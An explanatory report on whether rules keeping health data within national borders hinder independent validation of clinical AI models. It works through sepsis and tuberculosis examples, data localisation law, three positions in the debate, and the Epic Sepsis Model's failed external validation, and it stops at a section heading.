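# Does keeping health data national undermine independent testing of clinical AI?

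## What independent testing requires and what it means to keep data national

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that estimates something about a patient from medical data, such as whether a chest X-ray shows tuberculosis or whether someone on a ward is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals use triage models to decide who needs attention first and diagnostic models to help establish what is wrong. Developers often build a model from one country's patient records and then offer it everywhere. But many governments require health data to stay in the country or attach conditions to its leaving. People who work on health data disagree about whether such rules also stop outsiders from checking that the models work.

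Suppose a company in country A trains a sepsis model on records from A's hospitals and sells it to a hospital in country B. A university in country C, with no stake in the sale, wants to find out whether the model works on B's patients. The model is in A, perhaps only on the company's own servers. The patient records are in B, and the people with the time and skill to run the test are in C. The university can't test the model unless something crosses a border, such as the model or the records, and B's law may limit what can cross.

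### Validation and independence

The company will have tested its model already. If the test used records from the same source as those used to build the model, it was an internal validation. Developers commonly train a model on a random 70% of the patients and test it on the other 30%, and they sometimes describe that second group as independent. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, reject the label because both groups come from one dataset.

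External validation tests the finished model, unchanged, on patients from a place or time not used to build it. Next year's patients at the same hospitals in A would count, and so would B's patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) say this tests reproducibility when the new patients resemble the old ones and transportability when they are deliberately different. They also observe that most external validations use whatever data are convenient. If the university tested the model on patients in C, that would also be external validation, but it would tell the hospital in B little unless B's patients are much like C's.

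A model's performance often looks excellent on the data used to build it and then drops on new data, even from the same population. Performance also varies between places and periods, which is why Collins and colleagues dislike the phrase "a validated model". The phrase shows only that somebody ran a validation study, which may have found that the model performed badly.

Local validation means that a hospital tests a model on its own patients, either before it starts using the model or repeatedly afterwards. The Norwegian Directorate of Health advises this even for products with the CE mark that medical devices need for sale in the European Union, because the mark does not guarantee that a product will perform well with a particular hospital's patients, equipment and examination protocols. Hospitals should repeat the test, in full or in part, whenever the supplier releases a new version.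 They can do less testing if a similar hospital with identical equipment has already done it.

The Norwegian Directorate of Health calls a validation "external" when an independent party carries it out, whereas Collins and Riley use the word to describe where the data come from. A company can easily meet the second definition without the first by testing its own product on foreign patients and publishing only if it likes the result. An independent test is an external validation run and published by people whom neither the developer nor the seller controls. The hospital's local validation can qualify if the supplier does not run it and the hospital publishes the result.

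Counts of independent tests depend on what papers disclose. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, checked the author lists, funding and declared interests of 421 recent studies of CE-marked radiology software and classed 188 of them, or 45%, as independent of the vendor. Only 44 used data from more than one country. Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, found similar proportions for software that detects lung nodules, with 27 of 60 studies independent and 4 multinational. Among studies of marketed software that reads images of the eye, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* classed 50 of 131 as independent. This method is reasonable but shallow, because an author list does not show who ran the software and the count misses any study that a vendor suppressed.

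### Reading the numbers

As an invented example, suppose the company tested its model on 1,000 patients in A, of whom 100 had sepsis. The hospital in B also has 1,000 patients, but only 20 have sepsis. The model gives every patient a risk score and raises an alert when the score passes a chosen threshold.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| – alert | 80 | 16 |
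| – no alert | 20 | 4 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 980 |
| – alert | 90 | 98 |
| – no alert | 810 | 882 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model catches, here 80 of 100 in A. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it stays silent, 810 of 900. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right: 80 of 170 in A. If *p* is the frequency of the disease, then

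positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

The model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it equally well in A and B. Because sepsis is rarer in B, the same 10% false alarm rate applies to more people, and there are fewer true cases. Nearly half of the alerts in A are for patients who have sepsis, compared with one in seven in B.

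Real tests show the same effect on a larger scale. In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) tested 12 commercial programs that read chest X-rays on a sample of 774 South Africans, chosen so that a third had tuberculosis. At a threshold where Lunit, a South Korean product, had about 90% sensitivity and 68% specificity, about 58% of its alerts were correct. The researchers also modelled a population in which 2% had the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 5% of Lunit's alerts would be correct in that population.

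The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table allows a rough estimate. Pairing each patient in A who has sepsis with each who does not gives 90,000 pairs. In 64,800 of them only the patient with sepsis set off an alert, in 1,800 only the other patient did, and 23,400 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 76,500 out of 90,000, or 0.85. (A real AUC uses the full scores, which break most of the ties.) The same calculation for B also gives 0.85, so a buyer who looked only at the AUC would see no difference between the countries.

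Checking calibration would reveal one. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. Suppose the software displayed a risk of 47% beside each patient with an alert and 2.4% beside everyone else, the true rates in A. Those risks would add up to 75 predicted cases of sepsis among the 1,000 patients in B, but only 20 patients there have it. Collins and colleagues consider a loss of calibration more likely than a loss of discrimination (the ability that the AUC measures) when a model is used on new patients.

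Only disease frequency differs between the table's columns, but in practice sensitivity can vary too. An earlier evaluation had found that a threshold of 50 gave 90% sensitivity for CAD4TB, a Dutch tuberculosis reader. When Qin and colleagues applied that threshold to the same version of the product in South Africa, it caught 64% of cases. A product's AUC can also vary between sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across four American health systems for the updated Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use.

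### What a tester needs

To fill in the column for B, the university in C needs the model, or at least its score for every patient. Riley and colleagues stress that a validation applies the model as its developers specified it, without refitting. A published equation can be applied this way in a few lines of code. But many AI models exist only as a software package or on a particular server, so testing them depends on the company's consent. Three of the 13 companies that Qin and colleagues first invited declined to take part.

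The university also needs each patient's inputs as they stood when the model would have run. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a model meant for use before an operation must not receive measurements taken during it.

Testing also requires a reference standard, the diagnosis or outcome against which the tester judges the model's answer. This is fairly easy to establish for tuberculosis, because a laboratory can look for the bacterium in sputum. Qin and colleagues counted a patient as a case if either a culture or a rapid molecular test was positive. But their sample left out people with no symptoms and a clear X-ray, along with any cases among them, and the researchers think their figures for sensitivity and specificity are probably too high. Sepsis is harder because its labels often come from proxies, such as a combination of blood cultures, antibiotics and changes in an organ-failure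 score. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* warns that these may not match the diagnosis at the bedside. If hospitals in A and B use different proxies, the university's results will mix differences in definition with differences between the populations.

Independent testing also needs enough cases. For the South African test, 138 people with tuberculosis would have been enough to judge one product, but a fair comparison of all 12 required 291, and the survey had found 258.

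Finally, independent testing requires the freedom to publish the results. Collins and colleagues are fairly sure that favourable external validations are published more often than unfavourable ones, because journals have little interest in such studies and a model's developers have little reason to report that it failed. The published guidance reviewed in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* therefore favours external validation by independent researchers. A university that has the model, the records and the diagnoses still cannot provide an independent test if its contract lets the company veto the paper.

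### What "keeping data national" can mean

Keeping health data national may mean any of several things, and the university in C would have to deal with a different person in each case.

Data localisation is a legal duty to store or process data inside a given territory. Australia imposes one on its national system of electronic patient records through the *My Health Records Act 2012*, which was in force, as amended, in July 2026. Section 77 is headed "Requirement not to hold or take records outside Australia". The Datasphere Initiative's *Can Standardization in Policies be a Solution for Responsible Cross-Border Data Flow* describes a flat ban on holding or processing the records abroad, but the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, places the act in the middle of its scale of strictness because patients and registered healthcare providers can still access the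 records from overseas. Milder laws on the OECD's scale only require a copy to remain in the country, while the strictest forbid transfers altogether or allow them case by case.

A transfer restriction lets data leave only under certain conditions or to certain recipients. The best-known example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. *The international data governance landscape* (Bernier, Molnár-Gábor and Knoppers, 2022) explains that personal data can go fairly freely to a country whose protection the European Commission has declared adequate. For other destinations, the sender needs a further safeguard, such as standard contract clauses, or one of a few exceptions. If B is in the Union and C has an adequacy decision, the university's problem is much smaller.

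Writers draw the line between data localisation and transfer restrictions in different places. Bernier and colleagues treat laws with heavy preconditions for transfer as a less onerous kind of localisation, and the OECD points out that a complete ban on transfers amounts to a requirement to store data in the country. Anyone who claims that localisation prevented a test should therefore say which rule they mean, because a contract might have satisfied it.

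Data sovereignty means that a state, an institution or a community decides who uses its data and on what terms, wherever the data are stored. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026) explicitly distinguishes it from localisation and offers an Indian programme, Medical Imaging Datasets for India, as a model. In October 2024 the programme released 1,000 images of mouth lesions from six Indian cancer centres, under a licence that permits non-commercial reuse. Users downloaded the images 738 times within a month of their being added to India's national AI repository. The Indian institutions chose terms that allow a foreign university to use the images, but they could have chosen terms that did not, so sovereignty alone does not predict whether an outsider gets access.

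A hospital can refuse to share patient data even if no national law restricts sending it abroad. In a study of patient records from two trusts of Britain's National Health Service, the trusts' agreement with the company Sensyne Health did not allow the company to pass any patient data to third parties, according to the *Data Sharing Statement*. That restriction would have excluded British universities as well as foreign ones.

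Some refusals to share data help independent testing. The organisation that holds the South African X-rays withholds them from other researchers to reserve them for product evaluations. If developers could train on the images, good scores on them would mean little. By contrast, in *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2021) tested products on 1,032 X-rays from Vietnam and, after collecting every product's scores, gave the companies the test results and clinical data for use in training. This may well have improved the products, but it also made the X-rays unsuitable for testing later versions.

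### Three arrangements for a test

The university in C can ask for the data to be sent to it, as in the South African arrangement. With the approval of the national health department, the country's medical research council supplied anonymised X-rays, and the researchers stored them on a server of the Stop TB Partnership, an organisation in Geneva. They installed the products there, or on a rented cloud server if a product needed more computing power. They sent the developers only four trial files, which they excluded from the sample. Because the researchers controlled both the data and the software, they could run all 12 products on identical images and break the results down by age, HIV status or earlier tuberculosis. Lunit scored highest, with an AUC of 0.902, and RADIFY, a South African product, had one of the two lowest scores.

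Alternatively, the tester can go to the data. A secure processing environment is a controlled computer system in which approved users analyse records that they cannot take out. The university's staff would log in, run the model beside the records and leave with tables and charts. They could still examine individual patients' records and question a doubtful diagnosis. Hospitals have to build these environments first, and Weinert et al (2023) listed the requirements for one, a hospital-based infrastructure for developing, testing and validating AI. The company in A must also allow a copy of its model into the environment, and B's rules must permit the university's access. A law can govern access from abroad as well as storage, as Australia's does according to the OECD.

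The last option is to send the model to the data while the tester stays at home. Staff in B run the finished model on their own patients' records and return only the results, such as the counts in the table, so no record crosses a border. But the university has to rely on people in B to prepare the inputs and assign the diagnoses correctly, and it can examine only what they send back. When several hospitals or countries test the same model this way, it is called a federated evaluation.

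All three become difficult with a hosted model, one that runs only on its vendor's servers. In the Vietnamese test, three companies gave the testers direct access to their software, either online or as an offline box that could sit beside the images. The other nine, from countries including South Korea and Zimbabwe, downloaded the X-rays, ran their own software and returned the scores within a week. Codlin and colleagues admitted that a company could have had its radiologists read the images and adjusted the scores to match. They thought this unlikely, but they reported the two groups separately and placed more trust in the scores they had collected themselves. This arrangement also creates a legal problem, because the patient data go to the seller. If the company in A offers its sepsis model only as a hosted model, and B forbids the processing of patient records abroad, the hospital in B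 cannot lawfully send its records for a local validation or for ordinary care.

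## Three positions on national data rules and testing

A data rule can prevent a test, as when a hospital in B cannot lawfully send records to a hosted model. People disagree about how typical that case is. Many clinical researchers think that national rules weaken testing in general. Others see testing in a way that makes the rules largely irrelevant. A third group thinks that poorer countries and Indigenous communities can insist on tests only if they control data. The three groups rarely respond to one another, and most of their members write mainly about broader subjects, such as medical research or building models.

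### The rules weaken testing

The case for this position has four steps.

1. Clinical models often perform worse on patients unlike those in the data that developers used to build them.
2. Testers therefore need records from varied patients, including patients in the countries where hospitals will use the model.
3. National data rules keep many of those records from outside testers.
4. Some failures therefore come to light only after hospitals have started using the model on patients.

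Good evidence shows that clinical AI models tend to do worse at new sites. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that use routine hospital records to predict when intensive care patients will deteriorate. Only 84 (14.7%) tested a model at a different hospital. The AUC there was on average 0.037 lower than in internal validation, and it fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases. Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. Another review, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), covers 78 studies of software that recognises the standard views in fetal ultrasound scans. In the 27 studies that tested the software at a new centre, accuracy dropped by a median of 6.4 percentage points.

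These figures compare hospitals, not countries. Rockenschaub and colleagues could not tell whether the loss depended on where the data came from, because only 14 of the 84 studies used neither of two public American datasets, MIMIC and eICU. Another 36 used no other data. MIMIC, which appears in 67 of the studies, comes from a single hospital, so researchers worldwide are largely judging their models by how well they perform on that hospital's patients. The other data came from China, South Korea, Iran, several European countries and a few other places, but none came from Africa or Latin America.

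Rockenschaub and colleagues want test data to match a model's intended use, and they don't expect every model to work everywhere. They would test a model for Germany on data from a range of German hospitals, but would not take success there as evidence that it works in poorer settings. How much foreign data testers need therefore depends on where the company wants to sell its model. They need a lot if the company, like the one in A, wants to sell its sepsis model to hospitals everywhere.

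Several groups of clinical researchers believe that data rules cause the shortage, but this is harder to establish. In *Use of artificial intelligence for liver diseases*, Žigutytė, Sorz-Nechay and colleagues (2024) reviewed 55 posters from a European liver congress and attributed the lack of AI studies spanning several hospitals or countries to the difficulty of sharing data under different data protection, privacy and research ethics laws. *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs* states that privacy laws and institutional policies that restrict data pooling hamper external validation as well as training. According to *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI for gynaecological cancers, the field has few tests across countries, and governance and privacy barriers often keep useful data in silos.

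Each of these statements is a sentence or two of expert judgement in a review of another topic, and none of the reviews reports how many tests a law has stopped. The gynaecological review also describes an ultrasound study with 3,652 patients from 20 centres in eight countries, so the barriers are not absolute. Rockenschaub and colleagues write that privacy and security concerns discourage institutions from sharing data, which is a weaker claim than saying the law forbids it. They add that incompatible record systems often hinder institutions that do want to share.

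Their figures suggest that law is not the only obstacle. Two newer public databases of intensive-care patients come from Europe: AUMCdb from the Netherlands, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, and HiRID from Switzerland. Only seven studies used AUMCdb and three used HiRID. This may be partly because the databases are new, but researchers also seem to stay with the data they know, even when they could lawfully get more varied data.

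The most detailed legal argument is in *International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research* (2021), by ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM, three networks of European academies of science and medicine. Medical researchers mostly work with pseudonymised records, in which a code replaces the patient's name and the key is kept separately. European law treats these records as personal data. Removing the key and every other identifying detail would take them outside the GDPR, but would often also remove information the researchers need. To send pseudonymised records to a country without an adequacy decision, a European institution usually relies on standard contract clauses that neither side may change. Some foreign public bodies, including the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), cannot sign these clauses because their national law conflicts with them. The academies concluded that public researchers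 in this position had no workable legal route. Logging in from abroad would not help, because the GDPR also treats remote access as a transfer.

About 5,000 joint projects between the NIH and European countries were under way in 2019. The academies did not know how many involved sharing data, but thought the proportion was probably high.

The academies' main argument appeals to the interests of the patients whose data stay at home. If Europeans' records drop out of international studies, nobody will learn whether the findings apply to Europeans. The academies were writing about medical research in general and barely mention AI, but their reasoning applies to it too. If B's law keeps its records from the university in C, it protects the privacy of B's patients but makes it less likely that anyone will discover that only one in seven of the sepsis model's alerts for them is correct.

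The academies also report that the standard clauses have worked well for private universities and other private institutions, so the obstacle is narrower than a ban on exports. But a private company in a country without an adequacy decision may be able to obtain European records by signing the clauses when a government research institute in the same country cannot. If the institute wants to test an AI system that the company sells, the rule favours the seller over the independent tester.

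The last step of the argument is that failures are discovered late. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a commercial sepsis model that performed much worse than its users had expected when independent researchers evaluated it in practice. But that model, known as the Epic Sepsis Model, was American, and the hospitals were too. No national data rule kept the testers from the records, and the poor performance still came to light only after hospitals had adopted the model. Data rules can add to such delays, but removing the rules would not be enough to prevent them. B's hospital could also have tested the model before using it, whatever B's law said about exports.

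### The rules are largely beside the point

When outsiders cannot test a model, how much a hospital loses depends on how much it could have learned from a test elsewhere. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that it would have learned very little, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, a letter to the journal *Nature Medicine*. *All models are local* (2023) presents a longer version of the argument.

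Youssef and colleagues start from how much people rely on external validation. Developers are supposed to validate a model internally and externally and then study whether it benefits patients, but researchers rarely reach that last stage. External validation has become the final test before use, and people tend to regard a model that passes it on one or a few datasets as safe and reliable in general.

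Youssef and colleagues think this conclusion doesn't follow. A dataset chosen for convenience may not resemble the patients hospitals will use the model on. Even a well-chosen dataset describes one population at one facility during one period. The company in A wants to sell to hospitals it has not yet identified, so it cannot assemble representative test data for all of them.

Differences between hospitals matter most when a model uses information about how a hospital delivers care, which Youssef and colleagues call operational inputs. Suppose the sepsis model considers whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture. An order is a strong sign of sepsis in a hospital where doctors order cultures only when they are worried, but a much weaker one where they order them for nearly everyone with a fever. Even a well-built model can therefore work in the first hospital and fail in the second. Youssef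 and colleagues doubt that such models should be expected to work everywhere. If a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how that was possible.

As a hospital's equipment, treatment protocols and mix of patients change, an old test result gradually stops describing it, just as a result from one hospital may not describe a distant one. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) make much the same argument in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, pointing to differences in measurement procedures as well as in patients.

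Youssef and colleagues also object that an AUC does not measure usefulness, an objection that would hold even if every hospital had identical patients. Whether an alert helps depends on how staff respond to it. At two hospitals with the same software and the same AUC, staff at one may treat patients sooner while staff at the other learn to ignore the alerts. A test on old records from a third hospital would not reveal this difference.

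They therefore propose that each hospital validate a model itself. The hospital would first run the model on its own past records. It would then run the model in silent mode, scoring current patients without showing staff the scores, and compare the predictions with the patients' outcomes. It could use the data from this silent phase to fine-tune the model to local conditions, and would then repeat the tests for as long as it used the model. A hospital without suitable past records could start with silent mode. Youssef and colleagues cite a general model of patient deterioration that researchers adapted to COVID-19 with a small amount of data from the first weeks of the pandemic. Technology companies already routinely monitor and update the models they run, a practice known as machine learning operations.

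The Norwegian Directorate of Health lets a hospital skip some of its own testing if a very similar hospital has already done it. Youssef and colleagues are stricter and would want a pilot phase even then. They say that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients can still differ in workflow and equipment.

The two versions of the argument differ in strength. The published letter says that external validation is not enough to establish that a model is safe or useful. The longer version adds that it "may not even be necessary or critical", especially for models with operational inputs. A rule that prevents external validation does some harm if the validation is still useful, but deprives hospitals of nothing they need if it is unnecessary.

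Neither version mentions privacy law or the movement of data across borders, so the application to national data rules is an inference, though a natural one. The hospital in B already holds the records of the relevant patients, and its staff can test the model where the records are. B could forbid all exports of health data without preventing such tests. The main exception, again, is a hosted model.

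The disagreement over external validation is partly about terminology. The first local validation in B would also be an external one, and Youssef and colleagues present their proposal as a better application of the idea behind external validation. They object to relying on a result from somewhere else. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone other than the hospital needs to be able to run the test, and there are several reasons to think someone does.

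One problem is that a hospital may have too few patients. Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, reports simulations in which a reliable assessment required at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. The hospital in B had only 20 cases of sepsis, so the 95% confidence interval around the model's sensitivity of 80% runs from about 58% to 92%, which is too wide to tell a good model from a poor one. With 100 cases the interval would narrow to about 71% to 87%, but at B's rate of sepsis the hospital would need 5,000 patients to find that many. If it sees 1,000 such patients a year, that would take five years, too slow for repeated tests meant to notice changes quickly.

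The threshold of 100 is only a rule of thumb. Riley and colleagues, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, prefer to calculate the sample size needed for each model and setting, but they too find that many external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers. A large enough sample is easier to get for more common conditions and at larger hospitals. Hospitals in B could also combine their results. This would keep the data in the country, but the test would no longer be done by one hospital.

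Hospitals may also lack the skill to prepare the data and interpret the results. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) describes a related problem in its field, where few people understand both clinical oncology and the relevant data models, and the institutions that hold the data often have little dedicated funding to make them usable. Large centres tend to do this work, so if they face these shortages, a district hospital is unlikely to be better off. Youssef and colleagues expect access to historical data to become normal in healthcare, but hospitals would still need statisticians to analyse the data.

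A hospital may not be independent either. It may have signed a contract for the software before testing it, and its managers may not want to announce that they chose badly. If it has no experts of its own, it may ask the vendor to run the test. Fine-tuning also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so other hospitals can learn little about their own versions from a poor result at one of them, and the vendor can say that it has already fixed the problem.

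Finally, a hospital testing alone cannot warn others in advance. Suppose 50 hospitals in B buy a model that works badly in all of them. Under recurring local validation, each must discover this for itself, and a hospital that skips the test may never discover it. One external validation on a sample of B's patients, published before the first sale, could have warned them all. Rockenschaub and colleagues accept that one such study cannot show that a model works everywhere, but they still value external validation on existing records because it reveals defects early. They also argue that a model many hospitals may use should be judged by its accuracy across a range of hospitals.

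Many hospitals can therefore learn from one outside test that a product is not worth trying, but a local test can show a particular hospital whether the product works there now. Youssef and colleagues make a strong case that the outside test cannot replace the local one. Their case for dispensing with the outside test is much weaker, because they assume that every hospital has the patients, staff and will to find the faults alone.

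### Control over data supports testing

Vendors and hospitals often have little reason to publish bad results, but somebody with power over both could make them do so. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*, the paper about the Indian imaging programme MIDAS, treats control over data as a source of that power. Like the complaint about data rules, it starts from the fact that medical datasets come disproportionately from rich countries. The United States alone supplied 41% of the datasets in one large review of clinical AI studies, and none of the 110 public collections of MRI scans in another review came from low- or middle-income countries.

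The MIDAS researchers attribute the problem to unequal power, whereas most proposed remedies are meant to fix a shortage of data through more sharing. Developers in rich countries choose the data, report their own performance figures and obtain approval from regulators in rich countries. Hospitals elsewhere receive the finished product. Foreign access to Indian records would give developers more varied data, but it would not give anyone in India a say in what those developers must prove.

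Writers on data colonialism make a broader version of this complaint. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who did much to popularise the term in 2019, compare the mass collection of personal data with the way colonial powers took land and resources. In health, the worry is that records leave poorer countries for free and come back as products those countries must buy. This argument is mainly about who benefits, but it also matters for testing, because people who gave up their records without conditions have nothing left to bargain with when they want to know whether the product works for them.

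The MIDAS paper describes how control over health data could lead to tests of clinical AI. Hospitals and research institutes near the patients would keep custody of the records and set the terms for their use by others. They would grade each dataset from bronze to diamond on its representativeness, documentation, technical quality and governance, and outside auditors would check it before release. Public research institutions or accredited laboratories would then evaluate companies' models on the graded data. Governments would write the required performance into their rules for purchasing, grants and product approval.

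The paper's best example of such leverage comes from a rich country. It reports that an AI award from England's National Health Service pays the final instalment only if the applicant's algorithm meets targets for accuracy and fairness on a reserved part of a national collection of COVID-19 chest images. The Health Service could set this condition because it controlled both the images and the payment.

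Another premise is that people share more when they trust the terms. Some evidence for this comes from ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM, academies that want freer transfers. They cite a review of public attitudes that found wide support for sharing health data for research, provided the arrangements respect patients' values and protect confidentiality. They also cite a survey in 22 countries in which relatively few people were willing to donate their own data, particularly if several users would have access. This evidence concerns individuals, and it doesn't show that national control would reassure them. But it suggests that simply removing restrictions could make patients less willing to take part and so reduce the supply of records.

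Indigenous peoples have developed their own version of the argument. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). It wrote them to complement the FAIR principles, a widely used standard under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The network objected that FAIR makes data easier to share but ignores history and differences in power. Under CARE, a community should benefit from the use of its data and have authority over that use, and researchers should be able to show how their work supports the community.

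The principles cover data of all kinds, so applying them to clinical AI takes only a small extra step. A community with authority over its members' records could give a developer access on the condition that an outside group measures the model's performance on those members separately and gives the community the results. This would be valuable even where a national test exists, because a model can fail badly on a community that makes up 2% of a country's patients with little effect on the national average.

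However, CARE does not support national control in itself. A localisation law can keep every record in the country but let a ministry decide who sees them, with no role for the community. A community with real authority might share its records with a foreign university it trusts but refuse them to its own government.

The MIDAS researchers also want data to cross borders, with participating countries exchanging de-identified records under agreements that recognise one another's protections. They write that sovereignty takes more than "national firewalls", and they complain that few data protection laws in poorer countries deal explicitly with cross-border clinical research. They would probably agree with the European academies about many particular rules, but they disagree with them about who should set the terms.

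The evidence for this position has two weaknesses. Several of the paper's authors work at institutions that run MIDAS, and their figures show that people downloaded the data, not that anyone used it to test a product and found a fault. The programme's openness also makes its data less useful for testing, because developers can train their models on the images they download. A country that wants to test products on its data has to reserve some of it for that purpose, as in the English example and with the South African X-rays.

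The most serious objection is that a government with the authority to demand a test can also refuse one. Suppose B's health ministry has bought the sepsis model for every public hospital. A foreign university asks for records to test it, and a bad result would embarrass the minister. If B's law allows transfers only case by case, the ministry can refuse on privacy grounds. The same could happen if the developer were a national company that the government wanted to promote. Outsiders would find it hard to show whether a refusal was meant to protect patients or the government's interests, because both kinds of refusal look much the same.

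The MIDAS paper offers a partial answer by separating roles. One body holds the data, another runs the tests, and the dataset grades and audit summaries are public, which makes it harder for either body to hide a result. But the paper also recommends that governments designate or accredit the national institutions that do the testing. A laboratory that depends on the state for its accreditation may be quite independent of a foreign vendor but much less free to criticise a purchase by the state. National control over data supports testing only if those in control want to know the results, or if someone else can require them to test.

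### Where the positions part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy to give up for a better test and who deserves a say. But much of it depends on five questions of fact.

1. Does exposing a bad model take data from another country? If most failures would show up at a second hospital in A, national rules do less harm than the clinical researchers fear. If some failures appear only in patients like B's, somebody has to test on those patients.
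2. What do the rules forbid in a validation study? The complaint against them assumes that they stop testers from using the records, but a rule that a contract, a permit or anonymisation can satisfy mostly costs time and money.
3. What does a tester lose when the model travels to the data and only the results come back? If the answer is little, a country can keep its records at home and still allow outside tests, which would suit all three positions.
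4. Do agreements between countries open the data to testers? The European academies and the MIDAS researchers both put their hopes in common terms for sharing. Those hopes are misplaced if countries sign agreements and testers still cannot get the records.
5. How much does data law count beside the other obstacles, such as vendors who withhold their software and hospitals without the staff to run a test? The more these account for, the less a change in the law would achieve.

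## What failed validations show about where test data must come from

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented failure of a clinical AI model in everyday use. Researchers at one of the American hospitals that had adopted it found the problem in their own records. If most failures are found this way, laws that keep health data in the country do little to stop testers from finding bad models. But testers have sometimes learned things from patients in another country that data from the developer's own country had not shown, and the known failures are not a representative sample of all failures.

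### One hospital's records

Epic Systems supplies the electronic record software for 54% of patients in the United States and 2.5% of patients elsewhere, according to a statement by its chief executive in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 the company released a sepsis model for its customers. The model is a logistic regression that adds up weighted items from the patient's record and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100, which the software recalculates every 15 or 20 minutes. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic's documentation gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

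*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores for 27,697 adults admitted to Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of their 38,455 hospital stays. A score of 6 or more counted as an alert. The table below uses the paper's published totals, with some cells calculated by subtraction.

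| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, halfway between chance and the bottom of Epic's range.

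Even a correct alert helps only if doctors have not already acted. Most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model identified had received antibiotics promptly anyway. The other 183, or 7% of all patients with sepsis, had not, and the model found one such patient for every 38 alerts it raised.

Domestic records were enough to expose the model's failure, and none had to leave Michigan. The hospital already held both the patients' files and the model's scores. Epic's other customers were in the same position, and there were 170 of them, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Yet the Michigan study, which its researchers described as the first independent validation, did not appear until about three years after the model's release.

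### Epic's objections

Epic disputed the findings. It told Jercich that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it could only have added to the 1,709 missed cases, and it could not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. Michigan also used this threshold for its own alerts, which went off at a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

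The company also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That matters for a disease that kills as often as sepsis. Whether it justifies nearly 7,000 alerts depends on how much time staff have and whether they still pay attention to the alerts.

A better defence concerns the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, on how Epic built the model. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. Singh thought billing codes were too imprecise because hospitals bill differently, but he accepted that Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis. Epic and Michigan had used different definitions of sepsis. Epic later told Becker's Hospital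 Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that sepsis has no single, universally accepted definition.

A sepsis model's measured performance can depend on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one set of predictions from Epic's revised model against three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.85 under the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition, 0.89 under the international consensus definition (Sepsis-3), and 0.94 under the definition used for American hospital quality reports. The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, depending on the definition.

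That is a spread of 0.09 with no change in the patients or the model. The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's was larger, from 0.13 to 0.20, so the choice of definition probably explains some of that gap but not all of it. (The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different versions.) Testers in two countries who labeled cases by different definitions could likewise get results nearly 0.1 apart, even if their patients were identical.

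### When a prediction counts

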